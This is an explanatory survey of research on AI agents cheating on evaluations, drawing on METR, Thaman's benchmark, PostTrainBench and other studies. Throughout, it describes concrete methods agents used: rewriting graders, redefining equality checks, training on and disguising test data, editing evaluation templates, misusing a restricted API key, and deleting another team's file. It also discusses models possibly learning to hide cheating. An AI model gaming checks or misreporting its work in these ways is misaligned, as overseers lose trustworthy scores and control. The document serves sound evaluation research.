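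## How often do stronger agents tamper with the evaluator unprompted?

Agents much stronger than TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat tamper with evaluators unprompted, but how often depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in fewer than 1 percent of its runs on one set of tasks, in about 30 percent on another, and in every run of one task. Most published rates combine evaluator tampering with other kinds of cheating, so the rate for tampering alone is usually lower and often unknown.

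### o3 on two sets of tasks

METR's June 2025 report on o3 is still useful because it covers one model on two very different sets of tasks, though OpenAI has since released several stronger models. HCAST is a broad collection of software tasks, many of which an agent either passes or fails. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks in which the agent tries to get the best score it can, so it is closer to the experiments that tell an agent to improve a metric.

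METR found that an early version of o3 reward-hacked in 0.7 percent of its HCAST runs. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, or about 30 percent of runs. That average covers a lot of variation, as Atinafu and Cohen's 50 percent may too. METR found the RE-Bench hacks in three families of tasks, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run.

Some of these hacks involved tampering with the evaluator in ways the smaller models probably couldn't have managed. In one task, the scoring code compared the output of o3's program with the correct answer. o3 made its program return an object that redefined equality so that any comparison with it came out true. The scoring code accepted this output as correct, although the program had done almost no work. In another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its solutions with one that always reported success.

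Both hacks alter the scoring while it runs and can leave the evaluator's file untouched, so Atinafu and Cohen's hash check could miss them. A benchmark that detects all of a weak agent's tampering may therefore undercount a strong agent's.

METR suggested three reasons for the gap between the two sets of tasks:

- On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function. This makes the function easier to bypass and may also put the idea of bypassing it into the model's head.
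- The RE-Bench tasks may be harder, which makes honest work less attractive.
- METR used a different scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools and runs the loop.

METR did not vary these one at a time, so its data can't show which matters most. It also searched for cheating differently in the two sets. It had a model read the HCAST runs, but on RE-Bench it started from suspiciously high scores. That could account for some of the gap but surely not most of it. For the true rates to be equal, the model would have to have missed about 98 percent of the hacks in the HCAST runs.

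METR also paid skilled people to attempt the same tasks, with a financial incentive to score as high as possible. It knows of only one case of a person cheating the way the models did. This is the best evidence that the tasks don't simply invite cheating from anyone who wants a high score. However, the human testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR occasionally saw. METR says people without those options might have behaved more like the models. It also describes a close search of o3's runs but no equivalent search of the human ones, so the human count may be too low.

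### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its ReAct harness, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The cheating was common enough to make one of METR's main measurements unreliable.

METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, using the method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first estimates how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a human expert. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish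 a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

Before fitting the curve, METR has to decide what to do with runs in which the agent cheated. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent makes ten runs on tasks that take an expert 16 hours. It solves the task honestly in four runs, cheats its way to a pass in four and fails in two. If *b* is 0.5, the formula rearranges to:

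*h* = 16 hours × (successes / failures)²

The table sets the results beside METR's estimates for Sol.

| Cheating runs count as | Successes and failures in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 and 6 | 7 hours | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Nothing (discarded) | 4 and 2 | 64 hours | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Successes | 8 and 2 | 256 hours | over 270 hours |

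The example is so sensitive because of the squaring. When success falls off slowly with task length, a modest change in the success rate at 16 hours moves the halfway point a very long way, past the longest tasks, so it has to be extrapolated from the curve. METR warns that its tasks can't give reliable horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates for Sol are far above that. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

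METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. That is probably too low as a measure of ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the cheats as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them assumes that Sol cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If Sol cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and the estimate is too high.

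METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

After discarding the cheating attempts, METR had no data left for several of its informative long tasks, so Sol must have attempted to cheat in every run METR had of those tasks. This resembles o3's result on its worst RE-Bench task, and again a single overall rate would not show it.

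METR's results are less informative about evaluator tampering. METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. In one of its two examples, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Sol was trying to get the answers in both cases and did not alter the scoring. Some tasks also ruled out particular strategies, so not all the prompts asked only for a better metric.

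OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post before it was published. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, which seems believable given how unflattering they are to OpenAI.

### Cheats among the runs that look successful

METR had already found this problem in unreleased models. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to have completed them. In some runs that looked like successes on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

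The cheating rate depends on whether it is measured over all runs or only over apparent successes. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on long tasks. It succeeds honestly in 20, cheats successfully in 10, tries to cheat and fails in 5, and fails honestly in the other 65. It tried to cheat in 15 percent of all runs and cheated successfully in 10 percent. But 10 of the 30 runs that look like successes are cheats, which is 33 percent.

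The 33 percent figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust a high score, and the 15 percent figure for judging how the agent tends to behave. The 33 percent figure also changes with the agent's ability. If the agent succeeded honestly in 40 runs and cheated exactly as before, cheats would fall from 33 to 20 percent of apparent successes.

### Thirteen models on the same tasks

METR's evaluations mostly measure ability, and METR finds cheating incidentally. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures cheating directly by running 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on the same tasks in the same scaffold. The system prompt lists the model's tools and specifies where to find the task and where to write the output, but doesn't mention evaluation, cheating or monitoring. Most of the tasks require a finished piece of work rather than a higher score, so the prompts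 are closer to ordinary task prompts than to instructions to improve a metric.

The benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, searching logs for the cause of a fault, making a program faster, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each has six steps, which an agent can do separately or as a chain. There is always both an honest solution and shortcuts. Thaman says the benchmark adds no deliberate weaknesses beyond those common in existing test set-ups.

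In one log-searching task, the agent has to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed the folder, noticed an index file that the task never mentioned, and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. The answer was correct, so the run counts as both a success and an exploit. In a data-pipeline task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, saw that it never opens the trained model, and submitted plausible made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file.

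The table gives the exploit rates for six of the models. The hard variants have more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but leave the same shortcuts open.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

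The rate rose on the hard variants for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to mean much individually, but a rise across all 13 is unlikely to be chance. This supports METR's second explanation for o3's behaviour, because the hard variants are more difficult but offer the same shortcuts. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones.

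Rates also jumped in five-step chains. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. Thaman thinks this makes shortcuts more tempting.

Tampering made up only 19 percent of the exploits. The most common kind, at 31 percent, was skipping or faking a step that a later one depends on, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. The 13 models had an average exploit rate of 4.6 percent on the standard tasks, so tampering occurred in roughly 1 percent of cases. It was more prominent for o3, where it is listed first among the model's exploits. The difference between models seems to depend a lot on how their developers trained them, and Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models provides evidence on this question.

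The number of observations behind these rates is unclear. Each model attempted 40 task instances separately, and one exploit in 40 would be 2.5 percent, so rates of 0.6 or 0.9 percent must have a larger denominator. Thaman counts each step and each chain as one observation. Forty instances of six steps plus 35 chains would make 275, which fits the confidence limits in the paper. But the paper also reports rates as low as 0.3 percent for a single family, which would have only a quarter of those observations, too few to produce a rate that low. The gap between o3 and GPT-4o is far too wide for this problem to explain, but differences of a few tenths of a percent deserve no weight.

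The benchmark may also miss many exploits, because it detects them by applying fixed rules to a log of commands and file accesses. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits. But with a sample of 50, up to 7 percent of unflagged runs could still contain exploits (the upper limit of the 95 percent Wilson interval, 3.84 / 53.84). If 7 percent did, the real average would be more than double the reported one.

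### What hardening changed

Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit, in four ways. The table shows what each did alone to an average exploit rate that started at 6.5 percent. (This is higher than 4.6 percent, so it presumably covers a different mix of tasks.)

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Grader runs outside the agent's reach, with strict checks on format | 3.8% | 41.5% |
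| Agent can open only the files it needs | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Grader verifies each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| File names or codes vary between runs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

If the four changes reduced exploits independently, together they would leave about 1.3 percent. They left 0.8 percent, so they worked slightly better together than expected. The models completed 82.8 percent of the tasks with the changes and 83.2 percent before, a difference well within chance.

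That last result suggests the agents sometimes cheated even when they had an honest alternative. When the index file was gone, o3 found the identifiers honestly by searching the log. The agents could no longer read that file, so the fall in exploits reflects the changed environment and is only weak evidence of any change in the models' inclinations.

Locking the grader also reduced exploits more than any other single change here, but well over half remained. For agents like these, unlike the small ones in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, locking the evaluator is only part of a defence.

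### Newer models

All 13 models in Thaman's benchmark are now old, and some of the newest models appear to cheat much less. Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, launched a public tracker of model behaviour on December 1, 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic.

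Those two percentages match 2 and 157 cases out of 250, which would fit two variants of each scenario. If that is right, the 95 percent interval for GPT-6.2 Astra is about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. Either way, the gap between it and Gemini 3.8 Flash is very large. But the test covers more than tampering. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is careless or worse but has little to do with faking a score.

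OpenAI also reports a sharp improvement on its test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the rate at 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the largest improvements came in tests resembling a recent security incident that had embarrassed the company, while more realistic tests still showed comparable misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

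METR had anticipated results like these in its evaluation of Sol. It found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring because OpenAI could see the problem. It said that a later model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. The claim of improvement is therefore hard to test, because an honest model and one that hides its cheating would both produce a low rate. Still, the simplest reading of the fall from 48 percent to zero is that OpenAI trained the model to stop that particular behavior, though it is less clear whether the model also stopped similar ones.

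### Why the rates can't go in one ranking

The next table shows why it would be a mistake to compare these numbers directly. For example, they don't establish that two weak models cheat four times as often as o3.

| Agent and test | Rate | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-model agents, Atinafu and Cohen | 50% | Episodes | Changing how the score is computed |
| o3 on HCAST, METR | 0.7% | Runs | Any reward hacking |
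| o3 on RE-Bench, METR | about 30% | Runs | Any reward hacking |
| o3 on standard tasks, Thaman | 11.8% | Steps and chains | Six kinds of exploit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | 48% | Test cases | Going beyond the authorised target |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated use at OpenAI | 0.25% | Coding tasks | Actions a user would strongly object to |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan | 0.8% | Scenario runs | Tampering, self-defeating shortcuts and crossed boundaries |

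The Sol figure of 0.25 percent comes from replaying OpenAI employees' coding tasks with the new model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol's other figure is nearly 200 times higher. o3's rates also differ more than 40-fold. When one model's results vary this much between tests, a difference between two models in two different tests is almost no evidence about the models.

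The rates vary partly because some are measured per run and others per step, and a long run gives an agent more chances to cheat than a single step does. An agent with an independent 2 percent chance of cheating at each step would cheat at least once in about 11 percent of six-step runs.

The tests also differ in how much opportunity they give agents to cheat. METR tried to make its tasks robust to cheating before using them, whereas Thaman deliberately kept the weaknesses of ordinary test set-ups. OpenAI's test uses tasks that may have no honest solution. The same agent would therefore look much worse on OpenAI's test than on METR's.

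The prompts also differ. Atinafu and Cohen told their agents to improve a metric, Thaman told agents to complete a task, and some of METR's tasks rule out particular strategies. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats.

The studies also detect and define cheating differently. In one RE-Bench task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly believed were in its files, and METR counted this as reward hacking. Thaman's rules require a record of the agent touching a forbidden file or faking a result, so they might well not count the same behaviour.

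Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Thaman's results support the claim that o3 exploits shortcuts more often than GPT-4o, and METR's support the claim that Sol cheats more than earlier public models on the same harness. The effect of difficulty is also well supported, because Thaman found it in all 13 models with the shortcuts held fixed. If an agent rarely cheats on routine work, there is therefore little reason to expect the same rate on the hardest tasks, which are also the hardest to check by hand.

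## Do agents exploit test data without being told to?

Some strong agents exploit test data even when the instructions forbid it. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) told agents to raise a language model's score on a named benchmark without training the model on that benchmark. Some agents did so anyway. The explicit rule makes these cases harder to excuse than the same behaviour under a prompt that only asks for a better metric, which leaves more room for honest misunderstanding.

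### Ten hours to train a model

A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In each PostTrainBench run, an agent has ten hours to post-train a small base model for a target benchmark, using one H100 (a powerful Nvidia chip) and internet access. It gets no starter code or training data. The seven benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, function calls, creative writing and health advice, and pairing them with four base models gives 28 combinations. The researchers ran each leading agent three times on every combination, or 84 runs per agent, and most of the others once per combination.

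The agent's goal in the prompt is "maximum performance", and it can choose its own method within a few rules. It may not train on the benchmark's questions or answers, edit the evaluation script or its templates, or submit a model that it did not train from the given base.

The agent is not allowed to train on the test, but it can tune its model against it for ten hours, because it may run the evaluation script any number of times and the script uses questions from the benchmark itself. In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 scored its model on 150 of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval.

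After each run, another agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code and judges whether it used test data for training or used a forbidden model. If so, the run gets the untrained base model's score. Rank and colleagues warn that the judge may flag runs wrongly or miss violations, and they give no error rate. Its instructions class unclear overlaps with the benchmark as disallowed, so it may flag some harmless ones. It could also miss data that an agent downloaded with a one-off command that doesn't appear in the code.

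Agents had a lot to gain from cheating. The best one, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the untrained models and 51.1 percent for the versions their own developers had post-trained.

### Four ways to train on the test

Rank and colleagues audited a newer group of agents and found 23 cases of contamination, or test-data leakage, across five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 of these cases in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only audited agent with none.

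The most common method was to download the benchmark and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 did this with GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. It repeated the questions ten times so that the model it was training would memorise them, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was "to overfit to GPQA".

Other agents wrote test questions into their scripts and presented them as synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 labelled some of its examples as exact copies of numbered questions from BFCL, which tests whether a model can write correct function calls. In another run, it copied HumanEval problems and added "_custom" to the function names, but left the logic, descriptions and test cases unchanged.

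Some agents used a less direct method, studying the evaluation and tailoring training data to it. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and generated examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the files for HealthBench, the health-advice test, to learn which themes came up and what the graders rewarded, then wrote training data to match.

The last method was to train on a public dataset that already contained material from the test. Opus 4.6 used a collection of coding exercises that includes problems derived from HumanEval.

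The judge flagged 8 of Opus 4.6's 12 runs on HumanEval, compared with 4 of its 72 other runs. The average of 14 percent is therefore a poor guide to any particular task, as with o3 on METR's tests.

Opus 4.6 also never contaminated a run with one of the four base models, SmolLM3-3B. Rank and colleagues suggest that agents may base the decision to cheat on how trainable a model seems. The pattern is probably real, since if the flags were distributed at random within each benchmark, one of the four base models would have no flags only about 2 percent of the time. The explanation is less certain, because SmolLM3's starting ability doesn't set it apart. Given a few examples in the prompt, the untrained model solves 32 percent of HumanEval, which puts it between the two Qwen models.

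### Which cases were deliberate?

MiniMax's comment about overfitting leaves little doubt that the cheating was deliberate. So does the renaming of the HumanEval functions, which has no obvious purpose except to make the copies harder to recognise. In one run, Kimi K2.5 cheated deliberately but openly. After repeated failures, it submitted the official post-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work, and it noted in its script that all its training attempts had produced "garbage output".

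GPT-5.1 Codex Max's training on BFCL evaluation questions is the case most likely to have been a mistake. The public copy of BFCL has a subset named "train" that contains the evaluation questions, so an agent that follows the usual convention will train on the test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did this repeatedly in its 12 BFCL runs, with three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues say that it often failed to recognise what the subset was. It could have found out by comparing the subset with the evaluation questions, but a busy human engineer might well have made the same mistake.

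In one of the paper's headline results, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on BFCL, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. The researchers presumably counted that run as clean, since a flagged run would have received the base score. But this agent and benchmark had the most persistent leakage problem, and the result depends on the judge having caught every bad run.

Using the coding exercises derived from HumanEval may also have been a mistake, because an agent could do so without knowing where they came from. Generating data from test questions the model failed is harder to classify. Developers routinely study a model's errors and collect more examples of the same kind, and the judge's instructions allow agents to view the test questions. The problem is that these errors came from the test set, whereas much of the same work would have been good practice with a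 separate validation set.

Most agents knew that they must not train on test data. They often wrote this early in their runs, and many chose other datasets because of it. Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that removed examples containing any of more than 70 HumanEval function names. In another run, Claude noticed that the official post-trained Qwen model was good at function calls, reread the instructions and went back to the base model. But an agent's statement that it will follow the rule is weak evidence that it will still be following it several hours later.

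### A rule forgotten after seven hours

One run shows how this can happen. Some of the benchmarks use an OpenAI model as a grader, so the agent has a key to OpenAI's paid service. A notice in the evaluation script forbids using the key for anything but grading.

About two and a half hours into training a model for creative writing, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that generating training data with the key was disallowed, and it switched to public datasets. Its models kept producing garbled text. About seven hours in, it considered using the key to generate a few hundred examples, then ran a script that did so, and it did not mention the rule again.

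Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the text the model can take into account at one time. This is plausible. At the default setting, the agent used about 960,000 tokens in an average run, and its context holds 400,000, so a long run has to replace earlier text with summaries. The rule was also in a script the agent had read, not in its main instructions. But the agent had also been failing for several hours, and the record would look much the same if it still had the rule in its context and disregarded it.

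The data from the key were not test data, so this violation was not leakage. But it suggests that a test lasting a few minutes could miss agents that follow the rules at first and break them later.

### Edited evaluators

PostTrainBench also reports evaluator tampering. In early runs with simpler prompts, the Codex agent edited the code of Inspect, the framework that runs the benchmarks, to inflate its scores. Claude downloaded an official post-trained model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues responded by rewriting the prompt and adding the judge. They give no counts for the early runs, so readers can't tell how much the new prompt helped.

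Gemini 3 Pro later changed the evaluation without editing the evaluation script. The script chooses a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, according to the type of model. Gemini had trained SmolLM3 with the wrong template, so it changed the model's configuration to make the script identify it as a Qwen model and use Qwen's template. It disclosed this in its final message. A hash check on the evaluator would not have detected the change, because the script was the same.

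In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents made more direct edits that affected the published results. According to the changelog on the project's website, the researchers reran affected runs for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 in March 2026 because these agents had edited the chat template. Some of these edits may have been attempts to get a model working, but the published rules forbid them.

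The judge's instructions cover only training data and forbidden models. The 23 flags therefore leave out tampering, and PostTrainBench provides no rate for it.

### Do better agents cheat more?

Rank and colleagues note that Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. They see a correlation between capability and rule violation, and argue that the violations were not a matter of weaker models "cutting corners out of desperation". Their figures don't support the correlation once you account for the number of runs.

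| Agent | Average score | Runs | Runs with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 84 | 12 (14%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | 84 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (high reasoning effort) | 17.8% | 84 | 1 clear case (1%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | 28 | at least 4 (14%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9.5% | 28 | at least 2 (7%) |

The minimums for Kimi and MiniMax come from the number of benchmarks each cheated on, since each run covers only one benchmark. The single case for GPT-5.3 Codex may be from its medium setting, which the researchers also tested.

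Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as Kimi, and so more chances to be flagged. Per run, Kimi cheated at least as often, although its average score was less than half as high. Kimi's rate is uncertain because it is based on 4 cases in only 28 runs, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 31 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well as Opus 4.6 but had no violations in 84 runs, which puts the upper limit on its rate at about 4 percent. The difference between the violation rates of Gemini and Opus 4.6 is much too large to be chance.

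The scores are also a flawed measure of capability, because each flagged run counts as if the agent had achieved nothing. This may be largely why Opus 4.6 averaged only 24.7 percent on HumanEval and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 40.2 percent.

Some agents seem to have cheated partly because their work was going badly. Kimi submitted the official model after its own attempts had failed, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used the forbidden key after hours of garbled output.

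The researchers' claim that stronger agents find subtler ways to cheat is better supported, though it rests on a handful of examples. Opus 4.6 traced individual failures and disguised copied functions, while MiniMax loaded the whole test and said so in a comment. But Kimi was also fairly subtle when it studied the HealthBench grading criteria.

An agent must be somewhat capable to cheat at all. Qwen3 Max often stopped early without producing a working model, so it would have had little to gain from the test data. Above that level, which developer made the agent seems to matter more than how capable it is. The much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8 percent of cases on Gray Swan's tracker.

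PostTrainBench's newer results don't answer the question. Opus 4.7 took first place on the website in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 joined the leaderboard a few days later. The best average score rose to 27.9 percent in the version of *PostTrainBench* (2026) for ICML, a machine-learning conference. But the incidents listed on the website all come from earlier agents, so there is no violation rate to compare with the higher scores.

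### Memorising answers from the score report

Agents in the Quran recitation study had less to exploit, because they could not edit the evaluator and there was no separate test set to steal. Codex, running GPT-5.5, hard-coded answers instead.

Askarbekuly and colleagues call Codex's behaviour in this study "metric-maximizer" and Claude's "generalizer". They intend these labels to describe a few programs rather than the agents' general tendencies, and three runs per agent on one task are too few to support a broader claim.

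All six runs independently arrived at the same basic algorithm, which standardises the spelling, finds the likely chapter from short runs of words, and then aligns the transcript with the text. By the thirteenth experiment, Codex was only modestly ahead, with an error score of 0.026 to 0.044 compared with Claude's final 0.062 to 0.088. Codex gained the rest of its roughly tenfold lead in later experiments, as it wrote special cases for the remaining failures. One of its programs looked for a specific garbled transcript and returned the right verse for it. Another merged two verses if certain words were missing, a rule that fitted one recording.

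Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, although the instructions allowed 30 experiments or an hour. It refused to write special cases and called the remaining failures "structurally unwinnable". Because it stopped early, it's unclear whether it would have kept refusing. However, one Codex run had already hard-coded 19 verse numbers when it stopped after 16 experiments, so the number of experiments probably doesn't fully explain Claude's restraint.

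Codex stored individual answers for these recordings, but the developers wanted a rule that would work on new ones. This was not evaluator tampering, because the scoring code worked as intended. It was not quite test-data leakage either, because the researchers wanted the agents to improve their results on the original recordings and to read the failure reports that gave the answers.

However, both agents, including Codex, noticed that one recording seemed to have the wrong label and chose not to fit it. The researchers later confirmed the error.

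The agents also found information that the researchers hadn't meant to provide. In an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run read a Claude run's unfinished program through the project's shared version history. Claude twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory, although no later run used them. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs and gave each new run a fresh copy of the project, without the shared history or the test set. This fix didn't rely on the agents to obey an instruction not to look.

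### Why the small agents left the test data alone

Atinafu and Cohen's natural agents made no recorded attempt to use test data in 1,920 episodes, although their workspace contained leak files. The experiment differs from PostTrainBench in several ways that could explain this result.

The main reason is probably that the agents differ in strength. The agents in PostTrainBench build training programs from scratch, whereas the small agents may have been unable to use the leak files. The ease of editing the evaluator can't be the only reason, because the small agents left the test data alone even when the runner locked the evaluator.

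Longer runs give an agent more chances to cheat and more failures that might prompt it to. Kimi's substitution and the misuse of the OpenAI key both followed long unsuccessful efforts, and most of Codex's gains from memorised verses came late.

Agents with web access can get the test data even if the workspace doesn't contain it. The PostTrainBench agents knew the benchmark's name and could download it in one line of code. Web access also enables cheating outside machine learning. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges and found that 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, which included searching the web for published solutions.

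The two studies also looked for leakage differently, Atinafu and Cohen with a file log and Rank and colleagues with a judge. The table compares what each method could be expected to detect.

| How the agent uses the test | Log of forbidden file reads | Model that reads the code |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the benchmark and trains on it | Misses it unless the log marks the download as test data | Usually catches it |
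| Writes test questions into a script | Misses it | Catches it if it recognises the questions |
| Generates data from evaluation failures | Misses it, because the evaluation script may open the test | Catches it if the code shows where the data came from |
| Trains on a dataset derived from the test | Misses it | Catches it if it knows the dataset's origin |
| Hard-codes answers from a score report | Misses it | Usually catches it |

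A file log would therefore have missed most of what happened in PostTrainBench. Still, the small agents probably did not leak test data by these other routes, because their workspaces contained leak files, which were the easiest route, and the log would have recorded any training script that opened one.

Because the studies differ in all these respects, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. The simplest test would be to run Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 in Atinafu and Cohen's workspace, with the same prompt and log. If these stronger agents used the leak files, ability would be the likely explanation. Rank and colleagues also gave some agents limits as short as one hour, so they could test the effect of run length with their existing data by comparing how often the judge flagged short and long runs.

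Newer benchmarks try to prevent agents from exploiting test data. *MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents post-train a model that handles images, sound and video. It gives them a development set for feedback and keeps the final test sealed in a separate container. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows agents only their scores on a selection set, blocks websites that hold the benchmark's data, and checks each run's file accesses, network logs and sources of training data. Such measures should prevent an agent from simply downloading the test, but they don't stop it from misusing the data it receives for feedback. Liu and colleagues still flagged suspected misuse of evaluation data in training.

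## How much depends on the wording of the prompt?

The wording of the prompt matters a lot for most recent agents. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) left the answers to 89 programming tasks where agents could find them. Without a warning about cheating in the prompt, four of the five agents they tested opened the answers or tests in about 33 percent of runs. The rate was 18 percent with an instruction to avoid hacking, and 1 percent with an instruction that listed the files to leave alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro responded much less to the general warnings, as did OpenAI's o3 a year earlier.

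### A ladder of prompts

Prompts can be ranked by how much cheating they seem to permit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used five prompts that range from requesting hacks to condemning them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used more restrictive prompts. They all asked agents to write code to a specification and forbade changing the tests, but the rest of the wording varied.

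| What the prompt does | What the lender might write | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for cheating | "Exploit any flaw you find in the evaluator" | Hu and colleagues |
| Makes the score the only goal | "All that matters is the number it prints" | Hu and colleagues |
| Asks for a better metric | "Raise the test accuracy" | Atinafu and Cohen; Prasad and colleagues, in a few early runs |
| Asks for a finished task | "Write a program that predicts repayment" | Thaman; Roth and colleagues |
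| Forbids some or all cheating | "Raise the accuracy, but leave the evaluator alone" | METR; Rank and colleagues; Prasad and colleagues; Roth and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues |

Few studies ask the agent only to improve a metric. PostTrainBench asks for the best score but bans training on the test data. Even the "score-only" prompt in Prasad and colleagues' main experiment forbids editing the evaluator or using the test labels outside it. Under these prompts, an agent can cheat only by breaking a stated rule or by finding a method the rules don't cover.

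The order of the ladder is also partly an assumption. "Raise the test accuracy" probably leads to more cheating than "write a program that predicts repayment", but none of these studies gave the same agents both prompts for the same task.

### What happens without the rules

Prasad and colleagues came closest to testing a strong agent told only to improve a metric. Before building their own benchmark, they deleted the four rules in PostTrainBench's prompt that ban particular cheats. An agent based on Claude then cheated in four of five runs on the HumanEval coding problems, and one of the models it trained scored 99.4 percent. With the rules in place, it cheated in none of four runs. If the rules made no difference, there would be about a 4 percent chance that all four cheating runs were ones without them. The runs differed in length and in the model being trained, so this evidence is only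 suggestive.

The same researchers tried to make five agents cheat in Karpathy's autoresearch project. They told some that the results were for a funding demonstration and set targets that no honest method could reach, but they saw no clear cheating. They credit the project's detailed instructions and fixed routine, which includes logging every experiment. Pressure in the prompt may therefore matter less than clear instructions on how to work, though there were only a few runs.

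In the main experiment, Prasad and colleagues compared the score-only prompt with one that added a warning against leakage, duplicated data and overlap between users. The cheating rate was 60.2 percent without the warning and 54.0 percent with it. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, with its rate falling from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not reduce cheating. The rate was 55.6 percent without this request and 56.3 percent with it.

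### Telling agents not to cheat

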